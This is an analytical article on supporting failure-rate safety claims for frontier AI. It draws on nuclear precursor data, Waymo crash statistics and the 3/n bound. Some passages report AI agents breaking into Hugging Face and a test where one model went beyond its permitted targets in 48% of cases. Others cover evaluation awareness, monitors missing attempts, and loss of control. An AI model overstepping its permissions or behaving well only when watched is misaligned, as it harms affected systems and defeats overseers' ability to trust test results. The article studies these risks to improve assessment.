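# Safety claims for frontier AI models without failure records or reference classes

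## Failure rates, operating records and reference classes

A safety claim is a statement that a system will cause a given harm at no more than a specified rate, or not at all. For example, a lift manufacturer might promise fewer than one serious fall in a hundred million trips. In established industries, engineers support such claims largely with an operating record, which is the number of failures and the amount of real use in which they occurred. The record for nuclear plants covers decades of operation, and the record for automated vehicles covers many millions of miles.

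Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, have nothing comparable for the harms that worry people most. Models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic answer questions, write software and increasingly work as AI agents, operating other programs and carrying out long tasks without a person approving each step. The feared harms include a model helping someone make a biological weapon, breaking into critical computer systems or escaping its operators' control. No such catastrophe is on record, but that could mean either that the danger is small or only that the models are new. Developers and regulators therefore need other evidence, and they need to know how strong a claim each kind can support.

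### The parts of a safety claim

An invented example of a safety claim is that an AI agent takes a severe unauthorised action in fewer than 1 in 10 million sessions. A session is one task or conversation from start to finish. An action is unauthorised if neither the user nor the company running the agent permitted it, and severe if it does serious damage, as when an agent breaks into a stranger's servers or destroys a hospital's records. The claim specifies a system, a harm, a unit of use and a maximum rate, and nobody could check it without all four. For example, "Our agent rarely does severe harm" can't be checked because it gives no maximum rate.

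*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the documents in which twelve companies explain how they will manage catastrophic risks. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and their thresholds often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) works through a safety argument in which a company, RobotCorp, adopts an argument from Google DeepMind but replaces the undefined term "severe harm" with a quantified threshold.

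A failure-rate claim needs its unit of use chosen as carefully as its ceiling. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches a sample objective with a yearly ceiling: a system poses unacceptable risk if it has a probability of 1 in 10 million or more per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. Suppose an agent handles a billion sessions a year. A ceiling of 1 in 10 million sessions would allow up to 100 severe unauthorised actions a year, while the yearly ceiling would allow one event with at least 1,000 deaths per 10 quadrillion sessions. One agent could meet both ceilings, since most break-ins kill nobody, but evidence that it met the first would fall far short of showing that it met the second.

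### Safety cases, and confidence in a claim

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in given conditions. Buhl and colleagues trace the practice to energy, petrochemicals and transport, where safety used to mean following design rules. Accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led people to doubt that building a plant to the rules made it safe. Under the newer approach, the developer writes the argument, a reviewer examines it, and a board or a regulator decides. Everyone assumes the system is unsafe until the argument persuades them otherwise.

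Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into objectives (the claims it must establish), arguments, evidence and scope (the conditions in which it holds). The objective has to concern outcomes, so a developer who shows that it used the best available testing techniques must still explain why using them makes the harm rare enough. Their sketch for a current frontier model relies on an inability argument, which holds that the model could not cause serious harm even if it tried. Experts choose capabilities that would be alarming, and tests then show that the model lacks them. The argument does not rely on a count of past failures in use, which is why safety cases attract an industry without a failure record and also why their strength is hard to judge.

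Critics of safety cases in older industries say the cases give false assurance. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence on whether safety cases work, though most practitioners consider them effective. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) argue that engineers developed the method for mature technical systems and that it loses value where risks are numerous, ill-defined or hard to model. It also cannot rule out a risk that nobody has thought of.

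A claim about an agent's failure rate is separate from an assessor's confidence in that claim. If an assessor is 95% confident that an agent fails in fewer than 1 in 10 million sessions, the assessor thinks there is a 5% chance that the true rate is above that limit. The same evidence supports less confidence in a stricter limit. For example, one body of evidence might justify 99% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 but only 50% confidence that it is below 1 in 10 million. A developer who announces "we are 95% sure that our agent is safe" blurs the claim and the confidence, because listeners cannot tell what level of harm counts as safe and may even take the remaining 5% for the share of sessions that go wrong.

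Buhl and colleagues propose that developers state their confidence in each claim separately from the claim itself. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and Krook (2025) tried to quantify that confidence for an argument that a model lacks the ability to assist cyberattacks. They found numerical estimates difficult to produce, although the attempt exposed weaknesses that a developer could fix. For the most basic claims in the argument, they used a Delphi procedure, in which several judges give estimates, see one another's reasoning and revise. All the judges were language models, which makes the estimates easier to reproduce and inspect. It remains unclear whether the estimates are right, because there is no operating record to compare them with.

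### Why the denominator matters

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by an amount of use, such as hours, miles, reactor-years or sessions. If two agents have each caused three severe failures, one in 3,000 sessions and the other in 3 billion, their failure rates differ by a factor of a million. The amount of use also matters when there have been no failures. An assessor can learn almost nothing about rare events from 50 sessions without a failure, but a good deal from a hundred million. A simple calculation shows how strong a claim a given amount of failure-free operation can support.

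The denominator should also include only use in which the failure could have happened. An agent that spends a session suggesting recipes has no chance to break into a server. If 99 sessions in 100 are like that, an agent that meets the ceiling of 1 in 10 million across all sessions may still go badly wrong in 1 in 100,000 of the sessions where it could. A developer can also lower the measured failure rate by attracting more people who want recipes, without making the agent any safer.

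Some systems, such as the software that shuts down a reactor in an emergency, act only when called on. Engineers measure their reliability by the probability of failure on demand, the chance that the system fails when called on once. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) describes the usual demonstration, in which the software must handle a set number of random demands without failing. If it fails partway, testers are inclined to fix the fault and restart the count from zero. Littlewood and Wright showed in 1997 that it is more cautious to keep the failure and the earlier successes in the count and assume that the fix changed nothing. An AI developer who patches a model after each failure and reports only its record since the last patch is being less cautious than this.

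The available counts of AI failures mostly lack a denominator, because they leave out the sessions that ended well. Public databases such as the MIT AI Incident Tracker collect incident reports. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a workshop, treats these databases as useful inputs but notes that such data often shows only that an incident occurred, not what tools or abilities the AI system displayed. Portals that track software vulnerabilities typically leave out AI's part in an attack even where other sources confirm it. Workshop participants also worried about under-reporting. The counts are therefore too low by an unknown amount, and a rise in reports could reflect worse models, more use or more diligent reporting.

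### Borrowing a record from similar cases

When people have no record for a particular case, they usually estimate the chance of an outcome from a set of past cases, called a reference class. A traveller might wonder whether the six o'clock flight to Oslo on 22 December will be late. In this made-up example, 15% of the airline's flights last year were late, as were 35% of its evening flights in December, and this flight was late on this date in two of the past four years. Each class gives a different answer, the better-matched classes contain fewer cases, and she can't determine by arithmetic which one to use.

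*Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) sets out a method for estimating AI risk before failure data is available. An analyst can fit a probability distribution to the well-catalogued failure times of machines, but workflows that include AI have no such record. The paper proposes using a "lookalike" distribution until AI data arrives. The analyst may take a known distribution and make its extreme outcomes more likely, or may borrow one from a comparable process and revise it as new observations show how well it fits. The method depends on this kind of correction. In the paper's worked example, a logistics operation, errors occur regularly, so revision can begin soon. For a harm that has never happened, there are no observations to revise with, and the estimate continues to depend on the first choice of lookalike.

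### Why a frontier model lacks a usable record

A developer tests a model before release, sometimes at length, but the model's operating record begins only on its first day of public use. According to *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5* (2026), Anthropic made that model the default for everyone on its free and Pro plans on 30 June, the day of release. Large numbers of people were therefore using it before any record of its behaviour in ordinary use existed.

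Developers also replace their models quickly. OpenAI and Anthropic (in the Sonnet 5 post and in Anthropic's *Announcements*) give these dates for some of their launches between 30 June and 9 November 2026:

| Date | Developer | Model |
|---|---|---|
| 30 June | Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 5 |
| 9 July | OpenAI | GPT-5.6 |
| 3 September | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra |
| 22 September | OpenAI | GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna |
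| 29 September | OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Sol |
| 26 October | OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Terra |
| 9 November | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 |

GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper companion to the flagship Astra, had been out for one week when its successor appeared. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) dates the next version, GPT-6.2 Sol, to 17 November, seven weeks later.

A model's operating record can keep growing after a newer model is released, but only for a short time. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists Claude Opus 4.1, dated 5 August 2025, as retired exactly one year later, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, dated 29 September 2025, as retired on 30 November 2026. Requests to a retired model fail. Anthropic acknowledges that one downside of this policy is that researchers lose access to models for ongoing and comparative studies. *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum,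 gives 11 December 2026 as the shutdown date for the August 2025 version of GPT-5.

A popular model could pass 10 million sessions quickly, but if it is soon replaced, the developer may not have time to find the severe failures among those sessions, establish what caused them and see whether the rate holds. The developer can then count the old model's sessions as evidence about the new one only by assuming that the two behave alike. Even a model that keeps its name can effectively change as people connect it to new tools and learn better ways to prompt it. The sample safety case by Buhl and colleagues includes a margin for one year of such improvements and for a limited amount of further training. Once the model has used up the margin, the developer must write a new case.

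The worst harms have never occurred. Ziosi and colleagues describe historical data as sparse or absent for improbable but very severe risks, and single out loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system, as a risk without relevant history. Older industries developed their safety practices by learning from accidents. Stelling and colleagues doubt that AI can do the same, because some of its possible harms are irreversible or global and would leave no opportunity to apply the lesson. *Dark Speculation* (2025) uses the economists Kay and King's term "radical uncertainty" for a situation in which people cannot even conceive of all the relevant events. Anyone who counts failures has to know what to look for, so the count will omit an unimagined harm even if its early signs were present.

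Tests could fill some of the gap if models behaved in use as they do in tests, but there is often reason to doubt that they do. Evaluation-deployment shift is any difference between test conditions and real use that raises or lowers a model's failure rate. In September 2026 OpenAI published results from a test it built after the Hugging Face incident, a break-in by its own agents that July. Researchers gave models difficult or impossible tasks and watched whether they went beyond the targets they had permission to touch. Without the safeguards that OpenAI runs in its products, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 0%. That is good evidence that Astra behaves better under this pressure. Neither figure is a failure rate in use, because ordinary users seldom set impossible tasks and the safeguards are normally on. The 48% is probably higher than the rate customers would have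 seen, and the 0% does not show how Astra would behave in situations the test left out.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested, or act as if it did, which researchers call evaluation awareness. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* lists this among its workshop participants' concerns. A model that behaved safely only during tests would still have an excellent test record. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* cites an analysis of the Google DeepMind argument that RobotCorp adopted. According to that analysis, the tests gave only weak support to the claim that the model lacked the stealth and situational awareness that would matter in deployment.

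### Frequent mild failures and rare severe ones

Developers still know a fair amount about how their models fail. Models get facts wrong, write faulty code and refuse harmless requests often enough for anyone with access to the logs to measure it. Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 showed a lower overall rate of undesirable behaviour in its safety assessments than the model before it. It also says, as TecAdmin relays, that Claude Fable 5.2 triggers about 55% fewer safeguard blocks on legitimate requests than Fable 5.1 did. These comparisons are possible because the events being counted are common in both models. If one request in a hundred goes wrong, a sample of 10,000 contains about a hundred failures. If one in 10 million goes severely wrong, an assessor who reads the whole sample will almost certainly find no severe failures, because it contains a thousandth of one on average.

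Developers lack a record of these rare, severe failures, and progress on mild failures is an uncertain guide to how often severe ones occur. Some severe failures may have the same causes as mild ones, in which case fixing the common errors would reduce both. Others may not, and one rate can even rise as the other falls. For example, a developer who loosens a safety filter will block fewer legitimate requests, which improves a mild failure rate that it can measure within days. But the looser filter may also let through the one request in many millions that it was meant to stop.

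## Operating records in nuclear power and automated driving

Nuclear engineers measure use in reactor-years, where one reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year. Gospodarczyk's *Powering progress with data* reports that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has gathered operating data for 55 years, directly from official sources in 38 countries. The IAEA's *Age Distribution* lists the number of running reactors of each age. Multiplying each age by its number of reactors and adding the results gives about 13,500 reactor-years for reactors up to 55 years old. GRS, a German nuclear safety organisation, counts 415 running reactors with an average age of around 32 years, which gives nearly the same total.

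That total leaves out closed reactors, including every reactor that has melted down. A fair count includes all closed reactors, few of which failed. They add several thousand reactor-years, so 20,000 is a reasonable round figure for the whole history of nuclear power.

### Counting damaged reactor cores

Regulators worry most about core damage, in which a reactor's fuel overheats and usually begins to melt. The three main accidents on record are Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986, and Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011, where a tsunami knocked out the power for cooling and three reactors melted down. Three accidents in 20,000 reactor-years is about one per 6,700 reactor-years.

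With only three accidents, the true rate could be quite different from the observed one. The 95% interval, which gives the range of rates that fit the count reasonably well, runs from 0.6 to 8.8 accidents per 20,000 reactor-years, a fourteenfold range. At the low end, three or more accidents would occur in 20,000 reactor-years only 2.5% of the time, and at the high end, three or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. A fleet of 415 reactors would have an accident about every 78 years at the low rate and about every 5 or 6 years at the high rate.

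The answer also depends on what counts as a failure. An assessor might count reactors instead of accidents, which gives five. She might also include lesser accidents in which some fuel overheated or melted, such as those at Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966, at Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980, and at Bohunice in Czechoslovakia in 1977.

| What counts as a failure | Count | Rate per reactor-year | 95% interval |
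|---|---|---|---|
| Major accidents | 3 | 1 in 6,700 | 1 in 32,000 to 1 in 2,300 |
| Reactors that melted down in them | 5 | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 12,000 to 1 in 1,700 |
| Those reactors and the four lesser cases | 9 | 1 in 2,200 | 1 in 4,900 to 1 in 1,200 |

The estimate triples from the top row to the bottom. The intervals for five and nine reactors are also too narrow, because the calculation assumes that failures are independent, but a single tsunami caused three of the failures.

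These rates average over early prototypes, the Soviet design used at Chernobyl and the reactors that started up last year, so none of them describes a particular plant. Counting past core damage can't show that a modern reactor damages its core less than once in 100,000 years, because even the most favourable interval in the table lies above that rate. A later section covers whether engineers' own predictions have agreed with the count.

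### Inferring core damage from common failures

Pumps, valves and diesel generators fail much more often than reactor cores melt, so engineers can measure their failure rates. They can also measure how often a plant loses off-site power, the grid electricity that runs its cooling pumps. In probabilistic risk assessment, engineers use these measurements to estimate how likely core damage is. They work out which combinations of failures would lead to it, then multiply the probabilities along each path.

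For example, suppose a plant loses off-site power once in 40 years. It has two emergency diesel generators, and each fails 1 time in 50 when needed. If the failures are independent, both generators fail 1 time in 2,500. If the operators then fail to cool the fuel by other means 1 time in 25, the plant would suffer core damage by this route once in 2.5 million years. Nobody could observe a frequency that low, but a large fleet has many power losses and generator failures to observe.

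The multiplication is less reliable than the counts. Suppose that 1 in 20 generator failures has a cause that also disables the other generator, such as contaminated fuel. Both then fail on about 1 occasion in 700, and the estimated risk of core damage rises three and a half times, to once in about 700,000 years, although each generator's failure rate is unchanged. Engineers have far fewer cases from which to estimate how often both generators fail together than how often one fails.

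### The Accident Sequence Precursor programme

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up the Accident Sequence Precursor programme in 1979 to look for real events that went partway along a path to core damage. It calls an event a precursor if the event made core damage sufficiently more likely without causing it.

Federal rules require plants to report certain operating events, and the programme's analysts check each report against a list of screening criteria. Plants filed 165 reports in 2024, and the analysts screened out 141 and examined the other 24 more closely (Hunter, 2025, *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*).

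They then use a computer risk model of the particular plant to calculate a probability of core damage. If an event such as a loss of off-site power upset the plant, they calculate the conditional probability of core damage, which is the chance that the event would have damaged the core, given what happened and what equipment was out of order. If equipment was out of order but nothing upset the plant, they calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* page, analysts use the inspectors' risk rating where a suitable one exists.

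The NRC counts a fault as a precursor if it raised the probability of core damage by at least 1 in a million. It calls a precursor "important" if the increase was at least 1 in 10,000 and "significant" if it was at least 1 in 1,000.

Whether a fault counts as a precursor depends partly on how long it lasts. At Watts Bar 2 in Tennessee in May 2024, an operator mistakenly closed a valve while the backup equipment was out for maintenance, which disabled both halves of an emergency cooling system. Another operator mistake during that time could have been serious, but the crew reopened the valve after 4 minutes, and the event did not count as a precursor. At Catawba 2 in South Carolina, a controller failed on the ventilation for one diesel generator's room. This seemingly minor fault lasted 274 days and counted as a precursor.

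The threshold for upsets varies between plants. It is either 1 in a million or the plant's conditional probability of core damage after a loss of the normal cooling systems that operators cannot reverse, whichever is higher. The NRC chose this rule so that ordinary shutdowns would not count. In March 2024 a transformer fire at Waterford in Louisiana had a conditional probability of 6 in a million and did not count, because that plant's threshold was 18 in a million. Four months later a loss of off-site power at South Texas 1 did count, although its conditional probability was lower, at 4 in a million. The number of precursors is therefore only a rough guide to risk.

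The NRC found ten precursors in 2024. One of them, a failed generator test at Waterford, was identified through an inspection finding, as the plant had not issued an event report for it. The NRC found 74 precursors over the ten years to 2024, the fewest in any ten-year period since the programme began. Nuclear News' *2025 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors* (2026) lists 95 operating US reactors, so the ten-year rate was about one precursor per 13 reactor-years.

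Hunter tested nine groups of precursors for trends and found one, a decrease at boiling-water reactors (p = 0.05). This is weak evidence of improvement, because nine independent tests would produce at least one such result about 37% of the time even if nothing had changed. He also concludes from the absence of increases that the industry's risk management and the NRC's oversight are effective. The data fit this, but with about seven precursors a year the tests would miss a modest increase. Generator failures accounted for 16 precursors in the last three years, which ties the programme's record, yet Hunter's test detected no trend in them.

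The total risk is even harder to track than the number of precursors. Two losses of off-site power account for about 65% of the risk from all 74 precursors, so one more or one fewer event of that size would have changed the decade's total by about a third. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* (2026) has since added a year to the series.

The early parts of accidents happen every year, and the programme gives the NRC data on them, but the last part of each calculation still comes from a model. If the model leaves out a path to core damage, the calculated probability of an event on that path will be too low.

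### Waymo's record against human drivers

Crashes are common enough that an assessor can count many of the outcomes that matter. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, reports 271.3 million "rider-only" miles through June 2026, meaning miles with no human driver in the car. Its cars drove those miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

Waymo compares its crashes per mile with those of human drivers in the same places. Its researchers take the human rate from police crash records and estimates of miles driven, keeping only passenger vehicles and leaving out freeways. They give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, because dense districts have more crashes. For crashes with any reported injury, they also raise the human rate because, by a federal estimate, 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police.

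The comparison also depends on whether crashes or crashed vehicles are counted. A crash between two human drivers involves two vehicles from the population being measured, while a crash between a Waymo and a human driver usually involves only one Waymo. Waymo therefore counts crashed vehicles per mile for both its own cars and human drivers. Dividing the number of crashes by human miles would make the human rate look too low.

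The table gives Waymo's results to June 2026. Some counts are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. The intervals come from an exact Poisson calculation on Waymo's crash counts, with the human crash rate assumed to be known.

| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
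| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Injury, intersection crash | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94–98% |
| Injury, pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Injury, motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |
| Injury, rear-end crash | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |

These differences are large, and chance alone can't explain any of them. Peer-reviewed studies with the same basic design found similar results at lower mileages. According to Jang's *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), Kusano and colleagues found 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury over 7.1 million miles. Their later study covered 56.7 million miles and divided crashes into eleven types. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that study's headline reductions as 96% for intersection crashes, 92% for pedestrian crashes and 85% for serious injuries. Waymo has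 since driven nearly five times as far, and the intersection and pedestrian figures have barely changed.

Dividing the data further, by crash type or city, leaves few crashes to compare. Waymo counted 9 head-on crashes with an airbag deployment where human drivers would have had 13, a difference that is not statistically significant. In Atlanta, Waymo had no serious-injury crashes in 8.6 million miles, a 100% reduction, but human drivers would have had only about two over that distance. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have had none about 15% of the time.

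Waymo has driven too few miles for a reliable comparison of its fatal crash rate with that of human drivers. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the human rate in the United States at 1.1 to 1.4 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so average drivers would have had three or four in Waymo's 271.3 million. This is a rough comparison, because the national rate includes freeways and country roads. Even with no deaths, Waymo would only just have shown with 95% confidence that it was better than average, and with one death it would not have shown this. Waymo's mileage is close to RAND's well-known figure of 275 million miles without a death, which the next section derives. Waymo agrees that it has too few miles to compare fatal crashes separately, and includes deaths in the category of serious injury or worse.

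### Criticism of the human benchmarks

Police records miss many human crashes. Waymo corrects for this with a national estimate, although under-reporting may differ between cities. The result does not depend heavily on the correction. Without it, the human rate falls from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's reduction relative to that rate falls from 82% to 74%. The comparisons for serious injuries and airbags use no correction, which probably favours the human drivers.

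Another criticism is that "human drivers" includes drunk drivers and people in old cars, so beating the average is too easy. Waymo replies that its cars replace average drivers, and that nobody has the mileage data needed to calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers. Insurance data allows a harder comparison, with drivers of newer cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than drivers overall, and 86% and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars. Limiting the comparison to the newest cars therefore makes little difference, but the study doesn't show how Waymo compares with a careful, sober driver.

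Waymo's cars are also often empty, which leaves fewer people to be injured in a crash. Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes in the federal data involved an unoccupied vehicle. In a sample of 167 driverless crashes, 28% caused an injury, compared with 66% of comparable human crashes. Among the driverless crashes with someone in the car, 44% caused an injury. He concludes that empty cars account for about 42% of the apparent difference in severity.

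Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, and that its airbags deploy whether or not the car is empty. The 82% reduction in airbag crashes supports this reply, since it matches the reduction in injury crashes. A rough calculation from Jang's figures also suggests that if every Waymo had carried a passenger and its injuries had risen in proportion, from 28% of crashes to 44%, it would still have had about 72% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

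Other differences remain uncorrected. Waymo adjusts for where its cars drive but not for the time of day, although crashes are more frequent late at night. Its main cities get little snow, and analysts cited by Quartz (2026) say the cars travel only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The record supports a safety claim about those roads, but a claim about a mountain pass in January would need separate evidence.

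Much of this analysis comes from Waymo, but outside researchers have checked parts of it. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund, found in 2026 that driverless Waymos were in 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers in the same areas and years, according to Jang. This reduction is smaller than Waymo's 82% for injuries, as expected, because it includes minor crashes and Waymo's advantage is greatest in severe ones.

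Jang's own study does not require mileage data because it compares the mix of crash types in 828 crashes of automated vehicles with the mix in police-reported human crashes. In rear-end crashes above a certain severity, driverless vehicles hit the car in front about once for every eight times that another vehicle hit them from behind. Human drivers hit the car in front as often as they are hit from behind. This imbalance also helps explain why Waymo's smallest reduction is in rear-end crashes, since Waymo has little control over the driver behind.

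### What makes these records usable

Nuclear regulators and Waymo both know how much their systems have been used. Few other operators of automated vehicles publish their mileage, so Jang studied the mix of crashes and could not compare crash rates.

Reporting is compulsory in both nuclear power and automated driving. The US road safety regulator requires operators of automated vehicles to report even crashes with minor damage, while human drivers leave about 60% of property-damage crashes unreported. But the operators write the reports themselves, and their descriptions can be incomplete even when the count of crashes is complete. Jang used a language model to sort these descriptions. Among crashes where the structured data named a police agency, the model classified 46% as not reportable because the description didn't mention the police.

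The designs also stay fairly stable, though less so for cars. A reactor can run for 40 years on the same basic design. Waymo changes its software and hardware, and it pools the miles from every release because a separate record for each would be too small. Its figures are therefore an average over past versions, weighted toward recent ones. Waymo relies on a separate safety case for each new release and does not treat the pooled record as proof that the release is safe enough.

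Finally, both industries have many small failures for each large one. About 41% of Waymo's reported collisions changed the speed of either vehicle by less than 1 mph. However, the ratio of small failures to large ones can differ between systems. Among the human crashes in Waymo's comparison, about 1 injury crash in 18 was serious or fatal. Applying that ratio to Waymo's 183 injury crashes would have predicted about ten serious or fatal crashes, but there were three. The same method would underestimate serious failures in a system that has few small failures but handles its rare emergencies badly.

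## How much failure-free operation a safety claim needs

A developer whose agent has never caused a severe failure cannot calculate a failure rate by dividing failures by use, because the result is always zero. The developer can still calculate an upper limit on the rate. An agent with a high failure rate would probably have failed by now, so each session without a failure rules out some of the higher rates.

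### The 3/n bound

Suppose an agent has the same chance, p, of a severe unauthorised action in every session. Its chance of getting through one session safely is 1 − p. If the sessions are independent, meaning that a failure in one doesn't change the chance of a failure in another, its chance of getting through n sessions safely is (1 − p)^n.

Assessors commonly rule out any value of p that would have produced such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest remaining value satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the 95% upper bound on the failure probability is about 3/n. After 300 sessions without a failure, for example, the bound is about 1 in 100.

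A developer can rearrange the formula to find how many failure-free sessions a claim needs. To claim fewer than 1 severe unauthorised action in 10 million sessions, it needs 30 million sessions without one. An agent that failed at a rate of once in 10 million sessions would average three failures in 30 million and have only a 5% chance of none.

The table applies the formula to several claims, assuming an agent that handles a billion sessions a year. The claim in the last row is the ceiling from Buhl and colleagues' sample objective for events with at least 1,000 deaths.

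| Claimed rate, per session | Failure-free sessions needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 1 day |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 11 days |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 3 years |
| 1 in 10 quadrillion | 30 quadrillion | 30 million years |

Eleven days without a severe unauthorised action would support only the claim that the agent causes at most 100 a year. To show that it causes fewer than one a year, the developer would need three years without any.

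The agent's true failure rate also has to be well below the claimed ceiling for it to have a good chance of passing. If the true rate is 1 in 20 million, half the ceiling, the agent has only a 22% chance of getting through 30 million sessions without a failure. At 1 in 100 million, the chance is 74%. If one failure does occur, the developer needs about 47 million sessions in total to support the same claim.

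### Road miles and flight hours

The best-known use of this calculation is by RAND, an American research organisation, which worked out how far automated vehicles would have to drive without a death to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) repeats the calculation. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, and 3 divided by that rate is 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take twelve and a half years to drive that far. For vehicles that do cause some deaths, RAND calculated that showing a rate 20% lower than that of human drivers would take about 5 billion miles.

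Aircraft have much stricter requirements. Some safety-critical equipment in airliners must fail less than once in a billion hours. By the 3/n bound, a test would need 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years, to show this. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites an estimate that even at that failure rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. Each aircraft has many critical systems, so the chance that at least one of them fails is higher.

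Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that testing cannot verify the very low failure rates such software requires. Their example, from NASA, is flight software whose probability of failure during a 10-hour flight must not exceed 1 in a billion. At that limit, the software fails once per 10 billion hours on average, so a tester running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for a failure. Running 10,000 copies would cut the wait to 114 years, but they note that the cost of these systems rarely allows more than ten.

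They also examined two ways to reduce the amount of testing. One is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. They reanalysed an earlier experiment in which one program's failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the flight requirement after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years. The corresponding times for the other five programs ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. The faults that cause frequent failures appear early, so each remaining fault takes longer to find and fixing it improves reliability less.

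The other approach is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and have the versions vote. If each version fails on 1 run in a million and the versions fail independently, two or more fail together on about 3 runs in a trillion. But the independence assumption is weak, as it was for the pair of diesel generators in a nuclear plant. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program processed a million inputs, and versions failed on the same input far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that makes one version fail is more likely to make another fail. Butler and Finelli calculate that at one run per second, the three-version system would fail about once in 100 million hours if the versions failed independently, but possibly as often as once in 100 hours if they did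 not.

An AI developer faces the same difficulty if it multiplies the chance that an agent attempts a harmful action by the chance that a separate monitoring model misses it. The monitor may miss attempts more often in the unusual situations where the agent is most likely to misbehave.

### An even chance of another failure-free run

The 3/n bound is an upper limit on the failure rate, but a regulator may care more about how long the system will keep working. Littlewood and Strigini addressed this with Bayesian statistics, in which an assessor starts with a prior, which gives each possible failure rate a probability, and revises those probabilities as evidence arrives.

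To represent an assessor with almost no prior knowledge, they gave every failure rate equal weight. After t hours without a failure, the assessor reduces the weight on each rate r to e^(−rt), the chance that a system with that rate would survive that long. Averaged over the new weights, the chance that the system survives another s hours is t/(t + s), which is one half when s equals t. A system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure therefore has only an even chance of running for another 1,000 without one, a 10% chance of running for another 9,000, and about a 0.1% chance of running for another million.

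The same formula applies to sessions. After 30 million failure-free sessions, the agent has about a 3% chance (30/1,030) of completing its next billion without a severe failure. This is consistent with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 1 in 10 million, because even a rate far below that would produce several failures in a billion sessions.

Littlewood and Strigini concede that giving every failure rate equal prior weight is unrealistic, because it puts nearly all of the weight on very high rates. They therefore asked what an assessor would need to believe beforehand to conclude, after 1,000 failure-free hours, that a system had an even chance of surviving a million hours. In one example, the assessor had to be 46% sure before the test that the system would survive that long. The test raised this to 50%, so almost all of the final confidence came from the prior.

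Littlewood and Strigini show that a developer's record of safe products gives only limited support for a strong prior about its next one. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and the assessor began with no view about it, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After nine successes, there is still a 1 in 11 chance that the next product falls short. For a frontier developer, even the nine successes would be doubtful, because nobody has shown that the earlier models met a strict failure rate.

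*Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) finds that the basic conclusion of their 1993 paper still holds and that some requirements have become harder to verify. The protection system of a proposed British reactor had to fail on no more than 1 demand in a billion, while the limit for the Sizewell B reactor 20 years earlier was 1 in 10 million. Littlewood and Strigini say that the 1993 paper set no fixed limit on what anyone can claim for software, though readers often took it to set one, such as 1 failure in 10,000 demands. How strong a claim can be depends on the system, the evidence and how much testing the developer can pay for.

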